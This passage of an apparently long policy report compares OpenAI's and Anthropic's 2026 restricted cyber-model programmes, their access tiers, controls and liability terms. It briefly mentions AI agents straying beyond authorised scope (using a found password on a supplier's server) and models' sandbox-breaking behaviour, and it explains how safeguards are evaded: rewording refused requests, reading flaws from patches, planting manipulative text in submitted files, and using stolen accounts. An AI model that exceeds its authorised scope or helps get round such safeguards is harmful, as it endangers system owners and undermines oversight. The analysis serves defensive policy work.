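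There is also some evidence from real software. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system that could let an attacker gain higher privileges, and three critical flaws in a widely used database. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said the model had finished in under a day work that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks of occasional effort. His claim is specific, but SpecterOps is a Daybreak partner and OpenAI chose the quotation.

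### Which controls are compulsory

OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards are riskier, whether because people misuse them or because the models themselves misbehave. For Blue and Red in general, it presents controls such as identity checks and monitoring as standard. It makes a weaker promise about partners' work, where safeguards "can include" several measures "depending on the work". The two statements, together with OpenAI's help pages, give this picture:

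| Control | What OpenAI requires | What it recommends or leaves to the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Checks on individuals, or an organisation-level review | Further checks can apply to a partner's engagement |
| Hardware security keys | Individual members must have one | No published requirement for organisations |
| Legal attestations | Part of access to Blue and Red | – |
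| Test scope | Users need authority over the system or its owner's permission | A defined scope can apply; OpenAI recommends software limits to enforce it |
| Logging | No general rule published for partners | Can apply |
| Monitoring | OpenAI monitors use of Blue and Red | It recommends that users also monitor their agents' actions |
| Human review | OpenAI describes partners as reviewing findings before acting | Oversight during the work can apply; OpenAI recommends more of it for riskier tasks |

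Identity checks differ between individuals and companies. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must show government identification and pass further checks, which also consider signals such as the health of their device. For a company, OpenAI may instead review the organisation as a whole, then rely on it to give access to the right employees. After finding a technical fault in its verification of individuals, OpenAI removed the affected members' access to Blue and asked them to apply again.

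To meet the hardware key requirement, members must use a physical device that holds a login credential nobody can copy, so a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. OpenAI originally set a deadline of September 1 but later gave existing members until October 1. Members who stop meeting the requirement can lose their access.

Yet this rule doesn't cover users of the most permissive models. With a few exceptions, individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI reserves Red for approved organisations, which follow a separate process. *GPT-6-Cyber*, a page in the software directory TrustList, reports that Red organisations must use single sign-on and make staff confirm logins with a second factor. That is good protection, but some second factors, such as codes sent by text message, are much easier to steal than a hardware key. A customer could reasonably ask a partner which kind its consultants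 use.

The attestations are a legal control. Users must also accept a policy that forbids them to exceed the permission they have for a system. If a consultant breaks this promise, OpenAI has grounds to end the firm's access, but the promise can't prevent the misuse itself.

Testing a system always requires its owner's permission. According to OpenAI, partners and customers then agree the boundaries of each engagement. OpenAI recommends enforcing these boundaries with permission settings that restrict which systems an agent can reach and what it can do. Without such settings, an agent that finds a password for a supplier's server might use it, even though the contract covers only the customer's own network.

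Logs would help the customer find out afterwards, if the partner keeps them. OpenAI doesn't publish a minimum period for keeping logs or promise that the customer can read them. OpenAI can monitor the traffic it sees for signs of misuse, but it doesn't necessarily know which addresses a customer agreed to have tested. The partner knows those addresses, so it is better placed to catch a test that strays beyond them.

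OpenAI "strongly" encourages users of Codex, its coding agent, to use auto-review, a setting that evaluates an agent's riskier actions before they happen and can block them. The setting is the default in some places but is not compulsory. OpenAI also advises users to run agents in an isolated environment, away from the open internet and sensitive live systems. That works well for examining source code, but testers can't follow the advice completely when a customer wants a penetration test of a live system. Human supervision and limits on the agent then have to make up for the missing isolation, and OpenAI mostly leaves those measures to the partner.

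### One engagement: Unit 42 Frontier AI Exposure Analysis

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Palo Alto Networks added OpenAI's models to Unit 42 Frontier AI Exposure Analysis, the part of its Frontier AI Defense service that searches for weaknesses. Palo Alto Networks' *Putting OpenAI Cyber Models to Work for Defenders* (2026) notes that "GPT-5.6 Daybreak" had not previously been available for commercial use. The company doesn't say whether this means Blue or Red. The service includes active attacks, which Sol often refuses to help with, so Red seems more likely.

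Suppose a hospital buys the service. Before any testing, the hospital and Unit 42 need to agree which systems can be tested and which actions are off limits, such as anything that could interrupt patient care. Palo Alto Networks' announcement doesn't describe this stage, but OpenAI's rules require the hospital's permission. The hospital would also need permission from any supplier whose systems it wants tested.

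Unit 42's consultants then direct the models to look for weaknesses such as software flaws, wrong settings, leaked passwords and systems the hospital has forgotten it owns. Palo Alto Networks uses a harness that sends each task to the model best suited to it, because different models find different flaws. This also lets the company reserve its most expensive models for the work that needs them.

In the next stage, the consultants and models test the weaknesses they have found by simulating an attack. For example, a leaked password might open a forgotten server, and a wrong setting on that server might expose the patient database. According to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks to run OpenAI cyber models inside customer networks* (2026), the aim is to learn whether an attacker could exploit a weakness and how far they could get.

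The consultants check the results against the company's own security data and write a plan that ranks the most useful fixes first. In the hospital's case, changing the password would block that one route. Correcting the setting would rank higher if it also blocked several others. The hospital can feed the plan into its normal system for assigning repairs.

It is less clear how closely people control the attacks. Palo Alto Networks says the models can now carry out complex offensive tasks "at machine speed and under Unit 42 direction". A consultant can't approve each action at machine speed, so "direction" may mean setting a goal and checking the results. Checking afterwards catches false findings but can't undo an attack that crashes a server. The hospital would need to know which actions the agent can't take without a person's approval.

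A hospital would also need to know which developers receive its data. Palo Alto Networks mentions both Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models when it explains frontier AI to customers, and its harness can switch between models from different companies. A hospital that has agreed to OpenAI's data storage terms hasn't necessarily agreed to another developer's.

Palo Alto Networks reports that 36% of the exposures it found matched no entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Some of these exposures may have been known for a long time, since a leaked password or a hospital's wrong setting wouldn't normally get a CVE entry. Palo Alto Networks also says that many of the exposures combine several gaps. The result supports the case for testing combinations, since a scanner that looks only for catalogued flaws would miss them. But the company doesn't say how many exposures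 or customers it counted, or how much OpenAI's models contributed.

### Access through Amazon Bedrock

Approved organisations can also reach the models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models from many developers. They need approval from both OpenAI and AWS. They must first enrol in Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), and then ask AWS for access, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. The rules on use stay much the same. AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI Daybreak Red*, which names OpenAI as the seller, limits GPT-5.6-Cyber to systems the buyer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

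The biggest change is in who can monitor how the models are used. AWS says its staff can't read prompts or replies while the model is processing them, and that customers don't have to share this data with OpenAI. AWS uses automated tools to look for abuse and keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days, though customers can ask it to keep nothing.

Amazon (2026) summarises this by saying the models are designed so that "no one can access customer prompts or outputs". That claim is broader than the engineering description, because AWS keeps and processes some flagged traffic. The setup will still appeal to a partner that handles a customer's source code and unpatched flaws, but it also gives OpenAI less to monitor. OpenAI had worried in April that it might know too little about people using its models through other platforms. Neither company explains in its announcement whether AWS will alert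 OpenAI to suspicious behaviour by an approved user.

Some controls are easier to apply on Bedrock. A partner can use its existing AWS rules to decide which employees may access the model, and AWS records that access in its standard audit log. AWS also lets organisations limit where their data can go. These tools help a partner supervise its own staff, but AWS can't use them to tell whether a hospital has agreed to a test.

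The choice of models is narrower on Bedrock, where OpenAI listed only two Daybreak models at the end of November, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. AWS's documentation lists GPT-5.6-Cyber in one region, Ohio, although the launch announcement named Northern Virginia. The model costs $13.75 per million input tokens and $82.50 per million output tokens in Ohio. An analysis that used 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $220, before any charge for the consultants' time.

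### What the levels offered by December

OpenAI released several new models in the autumn, and Blue did not keep up with them. The table shows what OpenAI offered approved organisations at the end of November:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
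| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Available |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Needs separate approval |

In August, Blue removed filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model OpenAI recommended for most defenders. By December, an organisation with only Blue approval had to choose between a newer model with standard safeguards and an older one that refused less. OpenAI said in November that it was working to give Blue organisations access to Astra with fewer refusals. Until it does, partners that want the newest general models with fewer blocks need Red approval, even for fairly routine defensive work.

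Approval alone doesn't change how the general models behave. An administrator has to switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and on the newer models the user also has to select it for each request. These steps reduce the chance that an employee will use a less guarded model by accident. They could also confuse customers, because a partner that truthfully says it has Daybreak Red may still run a particular job with standard safeguards.

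Partners also have to keep up with changes to the cyber models. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* gives developers a general name for the latest cyber model, and at the time that name pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber. A product that uses the name will move to a newer model when OpenAI changes which model it points to. This saves the partner some work, but the product's error rates may change even if no one has altered the product itself.

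GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, has the tightest access rules. An organisation with Red has to apply for it separately and, according to OpenAI, connect from internet addresses on an approved list. If it doesn't want OpenAI to keep its data, it must first set up a feature called Private Safety Processing. These rules are more concrete than the list of safeguards that "can" apply to a partner's engagement, and OpenAI can check most of them itself.

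The extra care probably reflects the model's abilities. TrustList, relaying another outlet's account, reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on a test of exploiting known flaws, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and that OpenAI raised its cyber risk rating from High to Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, and links to a system card, a document on a model's safety tests and known risks.

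In August, OpenAI promised to publish a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber "at a later date", but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The public evidence on the model's safety is therefore mainly the launch post, which rates its cyber risk High but not Critical and does not show how often it attempted something outside its authorised scope. GPT-5.6-Cyber was still the newest cyber-trained model open to every Red organisation, so partners may have been using it on customers' systems for almost four months without that information being public.

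## August to October 2026: Anthropic sends customers results, not model access

On August 21, 2026, eleven days after OpenAI let partners sell services run on its restricted models, Anthropic began offering results from Claude Mythos 5 to customers who could not use the model themselves. Companies on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. Anthropic also planned to put the model into its security partners' products, but said only that this was "coming soon".

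### The case for results only

Someone who can write prompts can keep rewording a harmful request until one version works. Anthropic wanted to reduce this risk by giving users only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. In the planned partner products, a customer would use an interface built for one task, which would run Mythos in the background and return only the product's intended output. Anthropic said it and its partners had measures in place to keep the model to that task, but it did not describe them.

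This output-only integration restricts both what customers can ask and what they can see. A product can restrict prompts and still return sensitive results, as Wiz's Red Agent does when it takes no prompts but returns proof that an attack works. So the lower risk that Anthropic describes also depends on the permitted output being fairly harmless.

### Claude Security

Claude Security had run on public models since April. By early June, it had helped to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop.

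In the August version, an administrator switches the tool on and a user picks a repository, which holds a program's code and its history. Customers must connect the repositories they authorise Claude to assess, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. Mythos 5 returns rated findings with suggested fixes, as Opus 4.7 did in the spring. The user can then make the change in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but a person must approve every patch. Claude Code runs on the models the organisation already has access to, so a Mythos scan doesn't give anyone Mythos for other work.

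That approval mainly protects the customer's software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) noted, citing work by 1Password and Veracode, that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. A reviewer may catch them, but the reviewer works for the customer, so the approval does not stop a customer who is scanning the code for malicious purposes.

On October 21, Anthropic released a version of Claude Security that scans a repository once and then checks every later change. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it also tracks fixes automatically. By Anthropic's count, thousands of organisations had found more than a million vulnerabilities with the tool since April. The number they had fixed would be more useful, and the new tracking should make it easier to count.

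The update also gave customers more influence over the scans and more detailed results, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf*. A team can describe its policies and how it runs its software. Claude uses this to write a threat model, which describes the likely attacks on the software. The team can edit the threat model, which guides later scans. Each finding now includes an explanation of how an attacker would reach the flaw. This helps a defender decide what to fix first, since a flaw that strangers can reach from the login page is more urgent than one in an internal tool. But customers can now write text that influences the model, and they learn more of what an attacker would want to know. The tool is still far from direct access to the model, because its task remains finding flaws in code.

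In early December, Anthropic connected Claude Security to GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic checks on code. The connection puts findings and suggested fixes into the pull request, where programmers review a proposed change (Smith, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*). Looking for flaws at this stage is fairly safe because the new code has usually not reached any users, so an attacker who learned of a flaw would have nothing to attack yet.

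Open-source projects can get a similar service free through OSS Scanner, launched on October 8. Projects opt in, and Anthropic's strongest models scan them periodically. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's own scans had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but that people had been able to review only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take almost two more years. A developer that sends out results instead of giving access to its model has to find enough people to check them or leave the checking to the recipients.

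### Partner products since August

Anthropic's August post named no partners or products. In October, Anthropic listed customer products as "not open yet" on its help pages. Vendors could apply to run a managed service on the restricted models but could only register interest in building a product. By early December, Anthropic was accepting applications for products whose users cannot direct the model. It aims to decide on applications in about a week, so it may already have approved some.

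Even so, neither Anthropic nor any partner appears to have announced a finished product that runs on Mythos in the way described in August, so the results-only products known to have shipped are all Anthropic's own. This adds to the concern about developers that compete with their customers. Claude Security had Mythos 5 from August 21, while a vendor with a rival scanner and no separate agreement with Anthropic had to wait at least six weeks before it could apply to offer the same thing.

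### A worked example: code in, patches out

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that takes a repository and returns patches. A user submits the code for a billing website, which shows a customer an invoice when the browser requests it by number. The tool returns a one-line patch that checks whether the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer.

The site's owner can install the patch. But anyone else who has the code now knows that the check is missing on the live site. Although the tool never wrote an exploit, they can read other people's bills without one by logging in and requesting other invoice numbers.

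Other flaws are harder to exploit, but an attacker can give the patch to another model for help. Even small models could write the exploit in the Amazon researchers' case, although a complicated memory flaw could still require a much stronger model.

| What a malicious user might want | With direct access | With the patch tool |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit | Can ask, and reword the request after a refusal | Nowhere to ask |
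| Advice during a break-in | Can ask | Nowhere to ask |
| An attack on a live system | Possible if the model has the right tools | Outside the tool's task |
| The weak points in someone else's code | Can ask | Can learn them from the patches |
| The most serious flaw | Can ask | Can see it if the tool rates severity |

An attacker may have another company's code from a theft, a leak or a former job. Anyone can get open-source code, so a criminal could scan a library that thousands of companies use and keep the patch secret.

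Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, looked at 300 flaws that Anthropic or Glasswing members had discovered using AI and found that attackers had exploited two, according to The Hacker News. This is mildly reassuring, but those flaws were public, so software makers and users had a chance to respond, whereas the owner of stolen code gets no warning when someone secretly scans it.

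Much of the protection therefore has to come from proof of ownership, rate limits, output checks and logs.

Proof of ownership addresses the problem most directly. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for code the customer owns, but connecting a repository mainly shows that the user can open it. A thief could copy stolen code into a new repository and connect that. A vendor could ask for better evidence, such as control of the company's main GitHub account or a long history of changes by its employees. But a strict ownership rule would block useful work, because most companies rely on open-source code they don't own and have good reason to check it. For that code, the vendor could send the findings to the project's maintainers as well as the user.

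Rate limits slow down bulk searches. If each account can scan ten repositories a month, searching 1,000 projects takes one account 100 months, or 100 accounts one month. Opening that many verified accounts would be difficult and conspicuous. But a thief with one stolen repository needs only one scan. The price is unlikely to deter the thief either, since reading a million tokens of code once costs $8 at the current Mythos rate for input tokens.

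A vendor can check the output to make sure the tool returns only patches. This is tricky because programmers usually include a test with a fix, to show that the old version fails and the new one works. For a security flaw, such a test triggers the flaw and may be most of an exploit. The vendor could leave out the tests and explanations, but customers would then find it harder to tell whether a patch works. No check can hide the flaw from someone who reads the patch carefully. The vendor also has to check the output even when users can't type anything, because submitted files can contain text meant to manipulate the model.

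Logs record who submitted the code and what the scan reported, but they don't prevent a scan. If attackers later use a flaw that a scan reported, investigators can look for an account that scanned the same code. This works only if someone keeps the logs. The October version of Claude Security did not support zero data retention, and Anthropic also requires retention for partner products of this kind.

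### The Cyber Verification Program before October

Penetration testers and malware analysts often need to instruct a model and follow up on its replies, so a tool that returns only patches is of limited use to them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which began in mid-April around the release of Opus 4.7, gives them direct access with fewer blocks. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked one morning and had approval by the afternoon.

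At first, the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sorted the work blocked by the company's filters into two groups. "Prohibited use", such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, had almost no defensive purpose and stayed blocked even for members. "High risk dual use" included exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools, and members could have those blocks lifted.

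Members had to let Anthropic retain their data. An organisation that normally used zero data retention could set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. It expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, so it provided an appeal form. OpenAI offered less to the applicants who complained on its forum.

Approval covered one Anthropic account, even if a company had several. On September 2, Anthropic told a company called Fintable by email that basic penetration tests, red teaming and bug bounty work would no longer be blocked by default for the approved account (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026).

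Security vendors also joined in this period, but their customers did not necessarily get anything new. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that the vendor ArmorCode would use its access in its own research and engineering teams.

### The three tiers of October 6

On October 6, Anthropic combined this programme with Project Glasswing and divided access into three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that each tier includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models. Members of the lowest tier can therefore use the same Mythos model as those in the highest, but with stricter filters.

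| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals, including security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters | Penetration testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is offensive | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks |
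| Tasks it opens | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, writing detection rules, confirming flaws | Penetration tests, red teaming, developing exploits and offensive tools | Penetration tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Work for customers, with separate approval | Managed services and constrained products | Managed services | Managed services |

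In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent. Its other filters, such as those for biology, stay on.

Anthropic tested the tiers with 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking skill. With Opus 5.5, the filters blocked all 50 tasks for someone outside the programme and 46 for a Defense member. They blocked none for a Red Team member, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards.

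In OpenAI's August test of GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, trained refusals did most of the blocking. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic seems to depend much more on filters. This lets it offer one model at several access levels, but it also means that a person who gets into a Red Team account faces few other barriers. The test does not show how often the Defense filters block legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic warns that members of every tier may still run into mistaken blocks.

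#### What applicants have to prove

An individual applying for Defense Access needs government identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs one piece of outside evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE list for finding a flaw. A small firm without either can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent client work.

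These conditions give small firms a realistic chance of joining. A single CVE credit shows some skill but is little evidence of how well a firm supervises its staff, so Anthropic also sets security requirements. Red Team members must use phishing-resistant logins and company-controlled devices, limit outgoing network traffic and run background checks. Their organisations attest that they meet these requirements, so Anthropic still relies partly on their word.

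The limits on users also reduce the number of people who could leak access, which was David Lindner's worry about Glasswing. If an organisation goes over its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose special access until it is back within the limit.

In October, Anthropic also published reasons why it might turn an organisation away. It considers the applicant's main business, the laws where it operates, and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant can reapply after seven days. Publishing these criteria answers part of the gatekeeper objection, but Anthropic alone still decides who meets them in the lower two tiers. Anthropic and the US government together vet every member of Specialized Access, according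 to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report.

### Work for customers

Membership in any tier covers only an organisation's own code, products and systems. A vendor that wants to serve customers has to apply again for each service or product, name a company officer who signs off on it and accept a separate partner agreement. A vendor that serves customers without approval can lose its membership.

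Anthropic sorts these offerings by who controls the model:

- In a **managed service**, the vendor's staff use the model and review the work before a customer receives it. The customer never sees the raw output.
- A **constrained product** is one that customers use themselves, without being able to direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for Defense Access and only with data retention on.
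- An **unconstrained product** is anything else offered to customers, such as one that lets them write prompts. Vendors can't yet apply to offer one.

These definitions are clearer than OpenAI's "bounded product workflows and curated outputs". The three products that vendors had built on public Opus models show how the definitions might apply. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 service would count as managed if its consultants review everything they deliver. CrowdStrike's AgentWorks would be unconstrained, because customers write the agent's instructions. Wiz's Red Agent attacks live systems, which goes beyond what Defense Access allows, so Wiz probably could not offer the same product on Mythos under the December rules, even though it might look constrained.

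The term "raw output" is less clear. Claude Security returns the model's written explanations in a fixed format, and Anthropic describes these as detailed findings instead of raw outputs. But a vendor could put nearly everything the model writes into a similar format, so Anthropic would have to look at what a particular product reveals.

Customers of some coding tools built on Claude can also link their account and apply for Defense or Red Team Access themselves. Anthropic then vets the customer as well as the company that makes the tool.

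### Where Glasswing went, and what Mythos 5.2 changed

The Glasswing members that Anthropic moved into Specialized Access kept their current models and existing terms without having to reapply. The tier's description doesn't fit all of them, since Glasswing includes browser and security software makers as well as organisations that test power grids. The move seems to have preserved members' existing access more than it sorted them by the work they do.

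Anthropic also updated Glasswing's results. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and the company's own open-source scans had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate depends on how similar the other partners are to those that answered, and partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to reply.

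When the tiers opened, Anthropic had a stronger model for security work than Mythos. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. A Red Team member could therefore get better results from Opus 5.5 without safeguards than from Mythos, and anyone could buy the filtered version of Opus 5.5.

Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, regained the lead with 76.3%. In another test, models tried to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%, so the number missed fell from about 400 to 190. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said the new model had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of Firefox (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Firefox is a demanding case because Mozilla had already spent months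 fixing bugs that earlier Claude models had found.

The release did not change the tiers, but more people could benefit from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than Mythos 5. Claude Security moved to Mythos 5.2, and Enterprise customers can use it there without joining the Cyber Verification Program. In early tests, the filters on Fable 5.2, the public version, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new filters are just as strong. If so, fewer ordinary programmers will need to apply for special access.

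### Vetting, limited output and monitoring compared

Anthropic's products and tiers combine three kinds of control, each with different gaps:

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting the person | Strangers, false identities, applicants with no security work to show | Stolen accounts, members who turn malicious, tests that go beyond the authorised scope |
| Limiting the output | Requests for exploits, and most attempts to reword a refused request | Whatever the permitted result gives away, such as the flaw behind a patch |
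| Monitoring use | Repeated misuse, including work split into harmless-looking requests | A single request that looks normal, harm done before anyone reacts, traffic that nobody monitors |

Vetting mostly happens before a person uses the model, so it can't show what they will do later. The group that used Mythos Preview without approval in April relied partly on a contractor's access, and the group's harmless requests would have been hard to detect through monitoring.

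Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described the October programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models with the filters removed. For a security firm, the monitored data may include a client's unpatched flaws. Anthropic proposes to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors data inside the customer's own infrastructure and entered public beta on November 24. Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) reported that the system can detect misuse spread across many requests, which a filter that checks one request at a time would miss.

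For members who are still exempt from data retention, Anthropic has to rely more on vetting and on filters that work in real time.

Claude Security relies mainly on limited output and retained data to guard against misuse, since its users don't go through the Cyber Verification Program. It gives little help to someone who wants an exploit written, but it is weaker against a thief with an Enterprise account who scans a single stolen repository, because that scan may look like any other. Red Team Access members, by contrast, can ask for exploits, so the protection comes mostly from vetting and monitoring, and Anthropic can't tell from a prompt whether the owner of the target system agreed to the test.

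## December 2026: who answers for misuse

When a partner's test damages a computer whose owner never agreed to it, the owner could seek compensation from the customer who ordered the test, the partner that ran it or the developer that supplied the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published contracts put most of the cost on the partner. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the owner can still sue any of the three.

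### The developers' contracts

Both developers use the word "Customer" for the company that signs their contract. In a partner programme, that company is the partner, not the hospital or bank it works for.

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's general Services Agreement, a company is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through an application it built. OpenAI indemnifies the company, meaning it covers the cost, if someone sues the company because OpenAI's service infringes their intellectual property. The company's indemnity to OpenAI is much wider and includes any claim related to the company's application. Apart from these indemnities, neither side owes the other more than the company paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, unless it was grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, part of an archive of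 online terms, lists the same exceptions in 2026.

Companies approved for restricted models accepted stricter terms. In August 2026, OpenAI's application form for Trusted Access for Cyber included an addendum that limited use to the approved company's own staff. The company could not share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent, and it had to notify OpenAI immediately if it suspected misuse. If anyone used the company's credentials in a way that broke the addendum, the company had to indemnify OpenAI against any resulting third-party claims, with no cap on the amount.

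Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* follow a similar pattern but differ in details that could matter in a dispute. Their liability cap has no exception for gross negligence, although it applies only as far as the law allows. Unlike OpenAI's addendum, they don't require a partner to indemnify Anthropic to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract.

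| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use restricted access | The company's own staff with a valid need | Set by programme terms shown to applicants |
| Checks on users | The company must keep its application details accurate | The company must help Anthropic verify its identity and use |
| Logs | No retention period for the company | No retention period for the company; Anthropic may keep and review data from designated models |
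| Reporting | Immediately, on suspicion of misuse | Promptly, if the company believes someone has compromised its account |
| What the company indemnifies | Use that breaks the terms, its own applications, its content | Its inputs, use that breaks Anthropic's policies |
| What the developer indemnifies | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| General cap | Twelve months' payments, but no cap on the company's liability under the addendum | Twelve months' fees, but no cap on indemnities |

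Suppose a partner pays OpenAI $2 million a year, and misuse of its account leads to a $10 million judgment against OpenAI. Under the August addendum, the partner would owe the full $10 million plus legal costs. If a failure by OpenAI cost the partner $10 million, the partner could usually recover no more than $2 million.

Customers have even less protection with beta products, because Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for them to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is lower. Claude Security launched as a public beta in April, and a customer using a beta product could recover very little if a bad patch broke the customer's software.

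Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish the agreement its commercial partners sign. OpenAI's application page, *Become a Daybreak partner*, contains no contract terms, and Anthropic shows its additional programme terms only to applicants. Since the August addendum forbids selling access without consent, OpenAI's partners presumably have either that consent or a different agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether partners must keep logs, submit to audits or carry insurance, or whether large vendors have negotiated a liability cap.

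Partners also negotiate many of their customer contracts privately, but a dispute between CrowdStrike and Delta Air Lines gives some idea of how the liability limits work. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. The trespass claim could proceed because Delta said it had not authorised the update. A customer could try both arguments if a partner's agent damaged its systems.

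### Permission under computer-misuse law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. A penetration tester therefore needs permission for each system, and a hospital's agreement to a test doesn't authorise the tester to enter its supplier's server.

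Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. But Congress excluded claims over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A supplier would struggle to sue a developer under the Act over a carelessly trained model, and would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person entitled to control it has not consented. The main offences require the accused to know this, so a consultant who relied on a forged letter of permission probably hasn't committed them. Supplying a tool is also an offence if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it for such crimes. A developer that vets its users can argue that it didn't believe this. Victims can't sue under the Act, so they would need to rely on general law, such as negligence.

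Legislators wrote both Acts with human intruders in mind. An AI agent can't have criminal intent in the legal sense, and its operator may learn what it did only afterwards. Prosecutors could charge someone who started an agent expecting it to break in. Without evidence that the person expected this, the dispute will mostly be about compensation.

### Product, reporting and model rules in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product whether people install it or use it online. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. A model inside a vendor's product would probably count as a component, so the injured person could sue both the vendor and the model's developer.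 Neither company can remove that right by contract, and a criminal's part in the damage doesn't reduce what they owe the victim.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data not used purely for professional purposes. If a defective security product crashed a hospital's servers, an injured patient could claim but the hospital couldn't. The directive also excludes services as such, so the patient would have a harder case if a consultant's managed service caused the harm.

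The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

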